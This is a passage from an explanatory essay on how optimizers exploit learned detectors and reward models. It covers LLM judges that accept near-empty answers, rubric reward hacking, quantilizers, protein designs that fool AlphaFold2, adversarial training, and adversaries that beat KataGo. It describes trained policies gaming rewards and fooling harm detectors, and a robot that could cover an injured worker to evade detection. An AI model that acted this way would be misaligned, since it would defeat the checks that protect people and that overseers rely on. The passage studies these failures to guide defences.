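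A test of the effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best true score grew in line with √(ln M), which explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. This growth is slow, since 500 times as much data makes √(ln M) only 40% larger.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-*n* sampling, K is roughly ln n − 1, so ten times as many candidates require about ten times as many comparisons. As in the warehouse arithmetic, the detector has to improve as the search expands, which is hard when examples of real injuries are scarce.

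The bound limits how much a policy can gain but not how much it can lose by searching too far. The normal distribution also rules out the very large errors that Kwa and colleagues worried about.

### Judges that accepted empty answers

Developers now often use a general-purpose language model as the judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge had the seemingly easy job of comparing the policy's answer to a question with the correct answer and deciding whether they matched.

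In one training run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, or word fragments. They were stock phrases for introducing a solution, with no solution after them, but the judge kept marking them correct. The policy had drifted toward these answers because they earned rewards, without anyone setting out to attack the judge.

The researchers then gave ten near-empty responses to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. To fix the problem, they took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it as incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained a small judge on all of it. The table shows how often each of several judges accepted the near-empty responses, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

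| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the failed run | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the repair | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The repair did not make the judge worse at ordinary grading. Its agreement with people was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge from the failed run had scored 0.88 on the same test, so its accuracy on ordinary grading had given almost no sign of the problem.

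This is good evidence for LeCun's view that engineers can find and fix such faults with little effort. The repaired judge even rejected phrases that were not in its new training data. But the test used ten fixed responses, and a low error rate on those can't rule out other responses that the judge wrongly accepts. A policy trained against the repaired judge would be rewarded for finding any that exist.

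Zhao and colleagues also tried having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered the large Qwen judge's average error from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the small one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The five votes come from the same model, so they are not very independent. Withholding the question from the judge worked better on mathematics, where the judge needs only the two answers. On one set of arithmetic problems, it cut the large judge's error from 87.6% to zero.

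### Exploited rubrics

Many tasks have no single correct answer. For these, developers use a rubric for each question, which is a fixed list of criteria such as "mentions the risk of bleeding". A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. This setup looks a lot like a fixed objective module that calls a learned detector.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Three more capable models from different companies checked the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

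| Training judge | Subject | Newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. Its performance on a separate medical test peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gains. With the strong judge, performance on that test was still improving at the end. A better detector therefore prevented the decline, at least for the length of this training, even though roughly a fifth of the new credits were still wrong.

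The judges mostly erred by crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, crediting claims that the answer only implied, or accepting a point on the right topic that wasn't the one the criterion asked for. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Larger policies showed the same pattern of exploitation as the small one, consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size.

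The rubrics had a separate problem that the strong judge did not solve. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

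Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance arises because listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. An objective made of harm penalties would consist entirely of criteria of the second, harder kind, and LeCun's simpler guardrails have the same difficulty.

How soon a policy starts exploiting a flaw in its reward depends on the flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a flaw to the reward in each of eight runs by giving the policy a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer or using certain words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In two of those six, it started after step 400, so checks that ended there would have missed it.

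The policy tended to find a flaw sooner when the irrelevant feature often appeared in good answers early in training, because each update then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to find. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy would have found these flaws too with longer training. The exploits also hurt performance. On health questions, the score of a model that learned to praise itself fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, while the same training without the flaw raised the score to 47.4.

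*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a policy can't rely on a simple template. This should make it harder to exploit a particular criterion. It seems less suited to a flaw that affects every criterion, such as a judge that accepts empty answers, because the flaw would remain whichever criteria were left out.

### Retraining the reward model

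Continual retraining worked well in Atari, and Gao and colleagues estimated how much it should help in general. If engineers divide a reinforcement learning run into *k* equal parts and train a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each part add up to d. Going from one reward model to four adds about 1.4βd, and going from four to eight adds about 0.7βd more. They expect the formula to fail if the parts become too short.

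The drawback is that an exploit usually has to happen before anyone can label it. An Atari agent loses some points this way, but a warehouse robot might have to injure someone first. Engineers could do much of the labeling in simulation, if it portrayed injuries realistically enough for the labels to carry over to the real robot. Labels can also be wrong, as they were when the robot hand fooled the people watching it.

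Retraining also conflicts with the idea of a fixed module. One compromise is to retrain the detector throughout development and freeze it before release. Ibarz and colleagues in effect tested this when they froze nine reward models that had already learned from an agent's mistakes. A new agent still exploited three of them. Freezing the agent as well would make the compromise safer, but LeCun's agent keeps learning and searching after release.

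### Several reward models at once

An ensemble of reward models makes the errors of any one model harder to exploit. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of three reward models. With harm detectors, using the highest injury estimate would be safer than averaging, because a harmful plan would then pass only if every detector missed it.

In the warehouse arithmetic, 10% of plans were harmful and the detector missed 1% of those. If three such detectors made independent errors, all three would miss one harmful plan in a million. A planner with 10,000 candidates would then pick an unflagged harmful plan about 0.1% of the time, whereas with one detector it would do so almost always. If the detectors instead shared a tenth of their misses, all three would miss one harmful plan in a thousand, and the planner's chance of picking one would rise to 63%.

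Shared errors are common. The ensemble members on the Wall task had learned from the same wrong labels, and the weak and strong rubric judges made the same kinds of mistakes. A 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles did better when their members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately, but even those members shared some errors, which the policies exploited.

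### Limiting how far the policy moves

Another option is to keep the policy close to its original behavior. The standard training objective for language models, as set out by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

average predicted reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping the training early. At any given KL divergence, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty kept the policy from going too far but did not improve the path it took. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

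Stopping early is still useful if engineers know when to stop. They can't judge this from the proxy score, because it usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal. They had the policy write answers given the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria during training, this likelihood should approach the likelihood given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap between the two likelihoods was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three checkers' scores peaked.

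For rare harms, the KL divergence has a serious weakness, because it is an average. Suppose a robot's ordinary behavior injures someone in one task out of a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is then

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

In the best-of-*n* example, the true score peaked at 4 nats. A limit far stricter than that would still allow injuries to become 10,000 times as common.

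### Quantilizers

A different kind of limit does cover rare harms. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It takes a distribution of ordinary behavior, such as what a careful human operator would do, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of it, rather than picking the action with the highest score. With *q* = 1%, for example, a robot could draw 1,000 plans from ordinary behavior and choose at random among the ten that score best.

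The guarantee follows in two steps. Picking at random from the best fraction *q* can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in ordinary behavior:

π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action causes and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behavior. If ordinary behavior injures someone once in a million tasks and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer's risk of injuring someone is at most one in 10,000 per task.

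The proof makes no assumption about the detector. Unlike the other remedies, it holds even if the detector gives its best scores to exactly the plans that injure people. A better detector can still lower the risk below the bound.

The guarantee is useful only if the ordinary behavior is rarely harmful. In the warehouse example, a tenth of the candidates were harmful because the planner proposed them more or less at random. Multiplying that risk by 100 gives a bound above 100%, which is useless. The designer needs a source of plans that are already quite safe, perhaps a policy that imitates people, but that sometimes produces plans worth choosing.

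This caution can sacrifice little value. If scores follow a normal distribution and the detector is accurate, the best 1% of plans average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best millionth average 4.9, less than twice as good, but the bound on harm is 10,000 times weaker. The loss would be larger for tasks where nearly all the value lies in very unusual plans, such as making a scientific discovery.

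Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any action more than *n* times as likely. With 147 candidates from a safe source, it is reasonably cautious. The guarantee weakens quickly with the cross-entropy method, because each round builds on the one before. In the idealized version described earlier, thirty rounds correspond to *q* = 10⁻³⁰, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because each update starts from the previous update's policy.

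A quantilizer that makes many choices in a row can also lose its protection. If it picks a whole plan at once with *q* = 1%, that plan can be at most 100 times as likely as in ordinary behavior. If it picks ten steps separately, the factor can reach 100 for each step, or 10²⁰ for the whole sequence. Choosing whole plans avoids this, but the quantilizer then can't respond to a worker who walks into the aisle halfway through a long plan.

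## Proteins designed to satisfy a structure predictor

A quantilizer limits harm by keeping its choices close to ordinary behavior. Protein designers adopted a similar restriction by trial and error, after searches against a frozen network produced sequences that scored well on the computer but failed in the laboratory.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Structure predictors such as AlphaFold2 are neural networks trained on known proteins to predict the shape from the sequence, along with a confidence score. A designer can use a predictor to design a protein by freezing the network, writing a fixed formula that rewards confidence, and searching for a sequence that scores well.

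This setup has the same main parts as LeCun's: a fixed formula, a learned detector and an optimizer. It also has a much better measure of the true score than most of the language model experiments, which used other models to provide that score. Researchers can make the designed protein in bacteria and test in the laboratory whether it folds or binds.

### Starting from a random sequence

Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, searched against a predictor called trRosetta. Researchers call this method hallucination, after programs that alter an image until a network recognizes a face in it. The search starts from a random chain of 100 amino acids. It then changes one amino acid at random, runs the predictor again and decides whether to keep the change, 40,000 times over. The score is

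F = D(P ‖ Q) − D(f ‖ f_PDB)

where D is a KL divergence. P is the network's prediction of the distances and angles between all pairs of amino acids, and Q is a background prediction from a similar network that doesn't receive the sequence. For a random chain, P is vague. The first term grows as P sharpens into a definite shape. The second is a penalty for using the 20 amino acids in proportions (f) unlike those in the Protein Data Bank (f_PDB), the public archive of measured protein structures.

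The search keeps any change that raises F. If a change lowers F, the search keeps it with probability exp(ΔF/T), where T starts at 0.1 and halves every 5,000 steps. A change that lowers F by 0.1 has a 37% chance of being kept at the start and practically none at the end.

The researchers generated 2,000 sequences this way. They inspected 297 high-scoring ones by eye, discarded those with faults such as internal cavities, and tested 129. Of these, 27 (21%) gave well-behaved proteins with the predicted kinds of local structure. The team solved three structures, which broadly matched the predictions. Most of the designs failed, but the search still did far better than chance, since a random sequence almost never folds.

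They also checked the designs with Rosetta, a program based on the physics of folding, which played no part in the search. For 82 of the 129, Rosetta's lowest-energy shape was close to trRosetta's prediction. Rosetta also favored the intended shape for the designs that the experiments confirmed, so screening with it might have removed some failures while discarding few of the designs that worked.

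### The ProteinMPNN repair

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), at the same institute, then tried a similar search against AlphaFold2 in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*. They wanted chains whose copies would assemble into symmetrical rings, so their score combined AlphaFold2's confidence with a measure of symmetry. The search usually settled on a shape within a few hundred steps. They tested 150 high-confidence designs, and virtually none gave a significant amount of soluble protein. The median yield was 9 milligrams per liter of culture. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the expected size and the expected local structure.

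This search was much shorter than trRosetta's but gave a far worse result, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how badly a search goes wrong. Anishchenko and colleagues had penalized unnatural composition and screened designs by eye, either of which may have helped. Assembling a ring is also harder than folding a single chain.

Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold2 scored confidently despite their unrealistic physical properties. A second predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, did not give confident predictions for most of the sequences, which suggests that much of the high confidence was peculiar to AlphaFold2. This result makes another explanation less likely, that AlphaFold2 had predicted the shapes correctly and the designers should have scored solubility as well. That would be a fault in the choice of what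 to score, as in Byrnes's heroin example.

The repair kept each design's backbone, the path of the chain through space, and replaced its sequence. The new sequences came from ProteinMPNN, a network that Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. It had learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank which amino acids tend to occur at each position in a given backbone. When given the backbones of natural proteins, it produced the natural amino acid 52.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta.

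Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 gave high yields, with a median of 247 milligrams per liter, and 50 had about the right size. (Dauparas and colleagues count 73 of the same 96 as soluble.) A stricter measurement confirmed the intended number of copies in at least 21. RoseTTAFold now gave confident predictions for almost all the sequences. Wicky and colleagues solved seven crystal structures, whose backbones differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

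The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the new sequences covered only some of the original backbones and had to pass a slightly stricter confidence threshold. These differences could hardly explain a rise from almost none to 74%. The original search had evidently found good backbones but bad sequences for them.

ProteinMPNN helps because it draws typical sequences instead of optimizing for the highest confidence. The researchers drew 24 to 48 sequences per backbone and used AlphaFold2 only to check them. The best-of-*n* bound implies that choosing among 48 samples can make a sequence at most 48 times as likely as it was under ProteinMPNN, while hundreds of successive improvements have no comparably tight limit.

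Designers can also discourage known exploits one at a time. *RosettaSearch* (2026) describes language models that propose sequences to raise a predictor's confidence. The models repeated short high-scoring motifs, added long runs of the amino acid alanine, and sometimes returned the natural protein they were supposed to redesign. The researchers wrote feedback to discourage these tricks. This feedback covers only exploits that someone has noticed, whereas ProteinMPNN makes unusual sequences unlikely in general.

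### When the shape is the problem

ProteinMPNN takes the backbone as given, so it can't repair a bad one. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* (2025), Pretorius, Nikov and colleagues designed solenoids, proteins whose chain winds into a long coil of repeated units. They scored candidates by combining AlphaFold2's confidence with the output of a second network trained to recognize solenoids. They then redesigned the sequences with ProteinMPNN and tested 24 designs that AlphaFold2 still scored highly.

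| Type of solenoid | Designs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helices | 5 of 6 |
| Helices and flat strands | 0 of 6 |
| Mostly flat strands | 0 of 12 |

Neither AlphaFold2's confidence nor that of another predictor, ESMFold, significantly distinguished the successes from the failures. The main reason for the failures may be that proteins made mostly of strands tend to clump or misfold, which makes them hard to design. But the search may also have exploited a bias in AlphaFold2. All the designed strand solenoids coiled to the right, although natural ones can coil in either direction, and Pretorius and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold2 favors right-handed coils for certain repetitive sequences.

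Resembling a natural shape did not prevent failure either. The successful designs were less like known structures than the failures, probably because all the successes were helical and the helical designs were the most novel. The researchers later changed the structure of the strand designs by adding caps to their ends, which yielded two proteins with the expected properties.

### BindCraft

Much of the field's effort now goes into binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for use in medicines and laboratory tests. Designers first used predictors only to screen candidates from physics-based programs. According to *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, screening with AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold raised success rates nearly tenfold. In *Behind the Paper*, the developers of BindCraft, a 2025 design program, recall wondering why they shouldn't design binders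 directly with AlphaFold2 if it was so good at picking them out.

BindCraft calculates how changing each part of a protein's sequence would affect a score based on AlphaFold2's prediction, then adjusts the sequence to improve the score. *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* explains that this gradient changes the input sequence, not the network's weights. LeCun's actor would adjust actions in the same way.

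*Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes several checks that follow. By default, a version of ProteinMPNN tuned for solubility redesigns the binder's amino acid sequence except at the surface that touches the target. A different version of AlphaFold2, which was not trained on protein complexes, then has to predict nearly the same arrangement of binder and target. The program also scores designs with PyRosetta, a version of Rosetta, and discards those that fail any filter.

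In the developers' first laboratory test, seven of nine designs bound the immune protein PD-L1. The developers report success rates of 10% to 100% across targets, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. These results are strong evidence that gradient search on a frozen network can produce working designs, not only adversarial examples. The redesign leaves the contact surface as the search made it, and that surface often binds its target. But the rates apply only to designs that passed the filters, so they don't show how often unfiltered designs would bind.

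Independent users had mixed results applying BindCraft to short peptides, which are smaller than the proteins it was built for. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports good binders for the cancer protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5, but none that blocked PD-L1 from binding its partner PD-1, even though PD-L1 had been the target of that first successful test.

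Computer benchmarks are a poor substitute for these experiments. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) mentions a hypothesis that hallucination outperforms other design methods partly because the same predictor is both the objective and the filter. The GRASP planner's results had a similar weakness, because the same world model was used to make the plans and to test whether they succeeded.

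### How well confidence forecasts binding

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a large laboratory test of this. Two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, ran the whole design process for a range of targets. They used public design programs and ranked the results mainly by the confidence of three structure predictors. Versions of ProteinMPNN generated most of the sequences. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins, and 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Of the 15 targets with usable results, 14 had at least one design that bound.

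Shanehsazzadeh used average precision to measure how well the predictors' confidence predicted binding. For each true binder in a ranked list, this metric takes the share of binders among the designs ranked at or above it, then averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of binders in the whole list. The three predictors' combined confidence scored 0.52 on average, against 0.31 for chance, so it was useful but far from reliable.

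Confidence gave almost no warning that a whole target would fail:

| Target | Designs that bound | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A, a growth factor | 54 of 90 | 0.72 |
| Nipah G, a virus protein | 19 of 90 | 0.72 |
| BBF-14, an artificial protein | 3 of 90 | 0.68–0.70 |
| 15-PGDH, an enzyme | 1 of 30 | 0.68–0.70 |
| MBP, a bacterial protein | 0 of 90 | 0.68–0.70 |

Seven predictors that had not contributed to the ranking did slightly better together, with an average precision of 0.57. This could be because the design process exploited the original three, but ordinary selection could also explain it. The delivered designs had all scored well on those three, so their scores varied little and gave little basis for ranking them. An ensemble of seven may also simply be better than one of three.

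Different predictors do seem to favor different designs. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared several on a large set of physics-based designs that a laboratory had tested without first screening them with AlphaFold. When each predictor selected its top 1%, the predictors found largely different true binders and few binders made every list, so requiring all of them to agree would discard most of the good designs. A harm detector that blocks a plan whenever any member of an ensemble flags it could likewise reject many safe plans. The result doesn't show whether the predictors also accept different *bad* designs, which is what matters for catching exploits.

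A check based on different principles can also add information. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (2025) analyzed 3,766 tested designs and found that predictor confidence forecast binding better when combined with physical measures, such as how well the binder's surface fits the target's.

### Cheap failures

These success rates are excellent for protein design because designers can throw away the proteins that fail. Shanehsazzadeh's AI models produced 41 ranked lists of 30 designs in their three main campaigns. Testing only the first design on each list would have found a binder in 20 of them, and testing the first five would have found one in 27. But a robot whose top-ranked plan injured someone half the time would be useless, however good its second plan was.

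The ProteinMPNN repair might still partly work for robots. A planner could search for a route, and a policy that imitates careful human operators could then fill in the movements, much as ProteinMPNN fills in a sequence for a given backbone. This should remove strange movements that score well only because of errors in the harm detector. But if the route itself runs through the spot where the worker is kneeling, the policy would have to follow it or abandon it, and ProteinMPNN has no equivalent of abandoning a route because it always keeps the backbone it is given. A separate check would have to reject the route, and it would have to be kept out of the planner's score so that the search doesn't optimize against it.

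Protein designers also have the advantage of the Protein Data Bank, which holds so many real proteins that a network can learn what a typical one looks like. A network could similarly learn what careful work by a robot looks like from recordings of such work, but the recordings would contain few emergencies, and an emergency may require the robot to do something that no operator in them did.

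## Image classifiers and Go programs trained to resist attack

Most of the remedies so far restrict the search or check its results without changing the detector. Engineers could instead try to make the detector hard to fool by training it on inputs that fool it. Researchers have done this with image classifiers for about a decade, and more recently with programs that play the board game Go.

### Training on the worst allowed change

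Adversarial training works like a game between two players. One alters each training image, within fixed limits, to make the classifier's error as large as possible. The other adjusts the classifier's weights to make the error on the altered images as small as possible. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote both moves as a single formula:

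min over θ of the average of max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, and L measures its error. The attacker chooses the change δ from the set S of allowed changes. Parthasarathy and colleagues used the same scheme to harden a world model.

The set S is small because it is meant to contain only changes that leave the image looking the same to a person. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat and truck. The attacker may change each brightness value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker ten moves per training image. Each move shifts every value by 2 in whichever direction raises the error,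 then pulls any value that has passed the limit back to it. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

If the error stayed small for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed. But the attacker can't check every change in S. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same error every time. This suggests that worse changes are hard to find by following gradients, though the researchers acknowledge that some could exist.

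### Where robustness stands

Their best classifier got 46% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack, a record in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model on each of three benchmarks under a standard set of four attacks.

| Benchmark | Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
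|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so these scores may understate what is now possible.

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from differences in network design. But when Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were still less accurate, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a newer defense that also increased robustness but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. In a harm detector, lower accuracy would mean more missed injuries or false alarms in everyday scenes.

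More computing power improves robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained 233 combinations of network and dataset, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to train a classifier that reached 73.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. The curves level off near 90%, and the researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. They conclude that progress will need better methods, not just larger scale.

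Some of the remaining errors are reasonable. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, reviewed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the team's best classifier and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those 727, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the 727 images, the classifier's score on the benchmark would rise from 73.7% to 79.5%, so about a fifth of the valid images would still fool it.

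A planner can also consider plans that change much of the image, such as moving the crate, turning the camera away or pulling a tarpaulin over the worker. Adversarial training gives no assurance about such scenes, because they lie far outside S.

The scores are also averages over images the attacker did not choose, whereas a planner can choose among many scenes and needs only one that fools the detector. Suppose each harmful scene independently has a 25% chance of having some small variation that fools the detector. A planner that could find these variations would have a 94% chance of fooling the detector in at least one of ten harmful scenes.

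### Pictures made by searching against a robust classifier

There is some evidence that training against small changes also helps against large ones. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from random blurs of color and adjusted the pixels for 60 steps to raise an adversarially trained classifier's score for a chosen category. This produced recognizable animals and objects, whereas a similar search against an ordinary classifier can end in a mosaic that the classifier labels a tabby cat.

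The search for new images allowed much larger changes than training did. The researchers measured the size of a change by squaring the changes to all 150,528 values in an image, adding them up and taking the square root. In training, the limit was 3, a typical change of less than 1% of the brightness range per value. In the search, it was 40, or about 10%. In another test, on nine groups of animals, the limit was 300, which is hardly a limit, since turning a completely black image white is a change of 388. The results still resembled the target animals.

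Santurkar and colleagues explain that adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on features too faint for people to see. Raising the classifier's score then requires adding features that people would notice.

With a detector like this one, LeCun's actor should gain much less from meaningless variations of a plan. To lower the predicted injury probability, it would usually have to change the predicted scene visibly, such as by leaving a wider gap between the crate and the worker.

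But the visible change could still be the wrong one, since covering an injured person with a tarpaulin also removes every visible sign of injury. Even a robust classifier can learn the wrong feature. In one of the paper's failed examples, an adversarially trained network that distinguished horses from zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so the researchers couldn't use it to turn pictures of zebras into convincing horses. A harm detector trained on volunteers in wound make-up might likewise learn to look for red stains, and a robot could then improve its score by wiping them off.

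The generated pictures also scored higher on a test that uses another network than their quality warranted. The Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, is higher for pictures that a separate network classifies confidently. On ImageNet these pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But on a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their pictures being "essentially adversarial examples", which often fool networks other than the one they were made for. A second classifier might therefore be a poor check on a plan optimized against the first, even if the plan looks sensible.

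Their classifier also labeled only 45% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against attacks with a smaller size limit so that it stays accurate, and narrows the search with a second network that generates images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture step by step. This produced better pictures than using an ordinary classifier. Both methods combine the classifier with a model of what real images look like, much as protein designers combined AlphaFold2 with ProteinMPNN.

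### A weak program that beats KataGo

Go is a test case where the learned component is already far better than people at its job. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, competing for territory and capturing groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when researchers attacked it, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A tree search plays out promising moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Researchers measure search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined.

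In KataGo, the network corresponds to the learned detector and the tree search to the planner. The rules of Go replace the world model. Because they are exact, KataGo never mispredicts how a move will change the board, though it can still misjudge who is winning.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to exploit such misjudgments. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients. It trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and used each copy's network to predict that copy's replies.

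Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers hand-coded a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

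Repeating the training against the protected version produced a more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then captures the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revises this only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97% of its games to this adversary. It still lost 72% with ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

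More search made KataGo somewhat safer but made the plans worse on the Wall task, probably because KataGo searches using the exact rules of Go. A deep enough search in Go reaches positions in which the loop has been captured, which corrects the network's mistake. A search inside a faulty world model cannot check its plans against the real outcome, however long it runs.

### Three defenses and new attacks on each

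KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by having 0.08% of the program's training games start from looped positions. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a new version that used just 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version when it used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each one. The table shows some of their results, with the original attack for comparison. The attacker's training compute is given as a percentage of the defender's.

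| Defense | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's training cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loop | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| None | Loop | 10,000,000 | 10% | 72% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
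| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Loop, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Loop, newly trained | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Different network design | Loop | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on looped positions for a year. One new adversary beat it with a different trick, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024, but another variation of the loop beat the May version.

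For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo with a modest amount of search nearly always beat the earlier adversaries. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The ninth-round adversary did much better against deep search.

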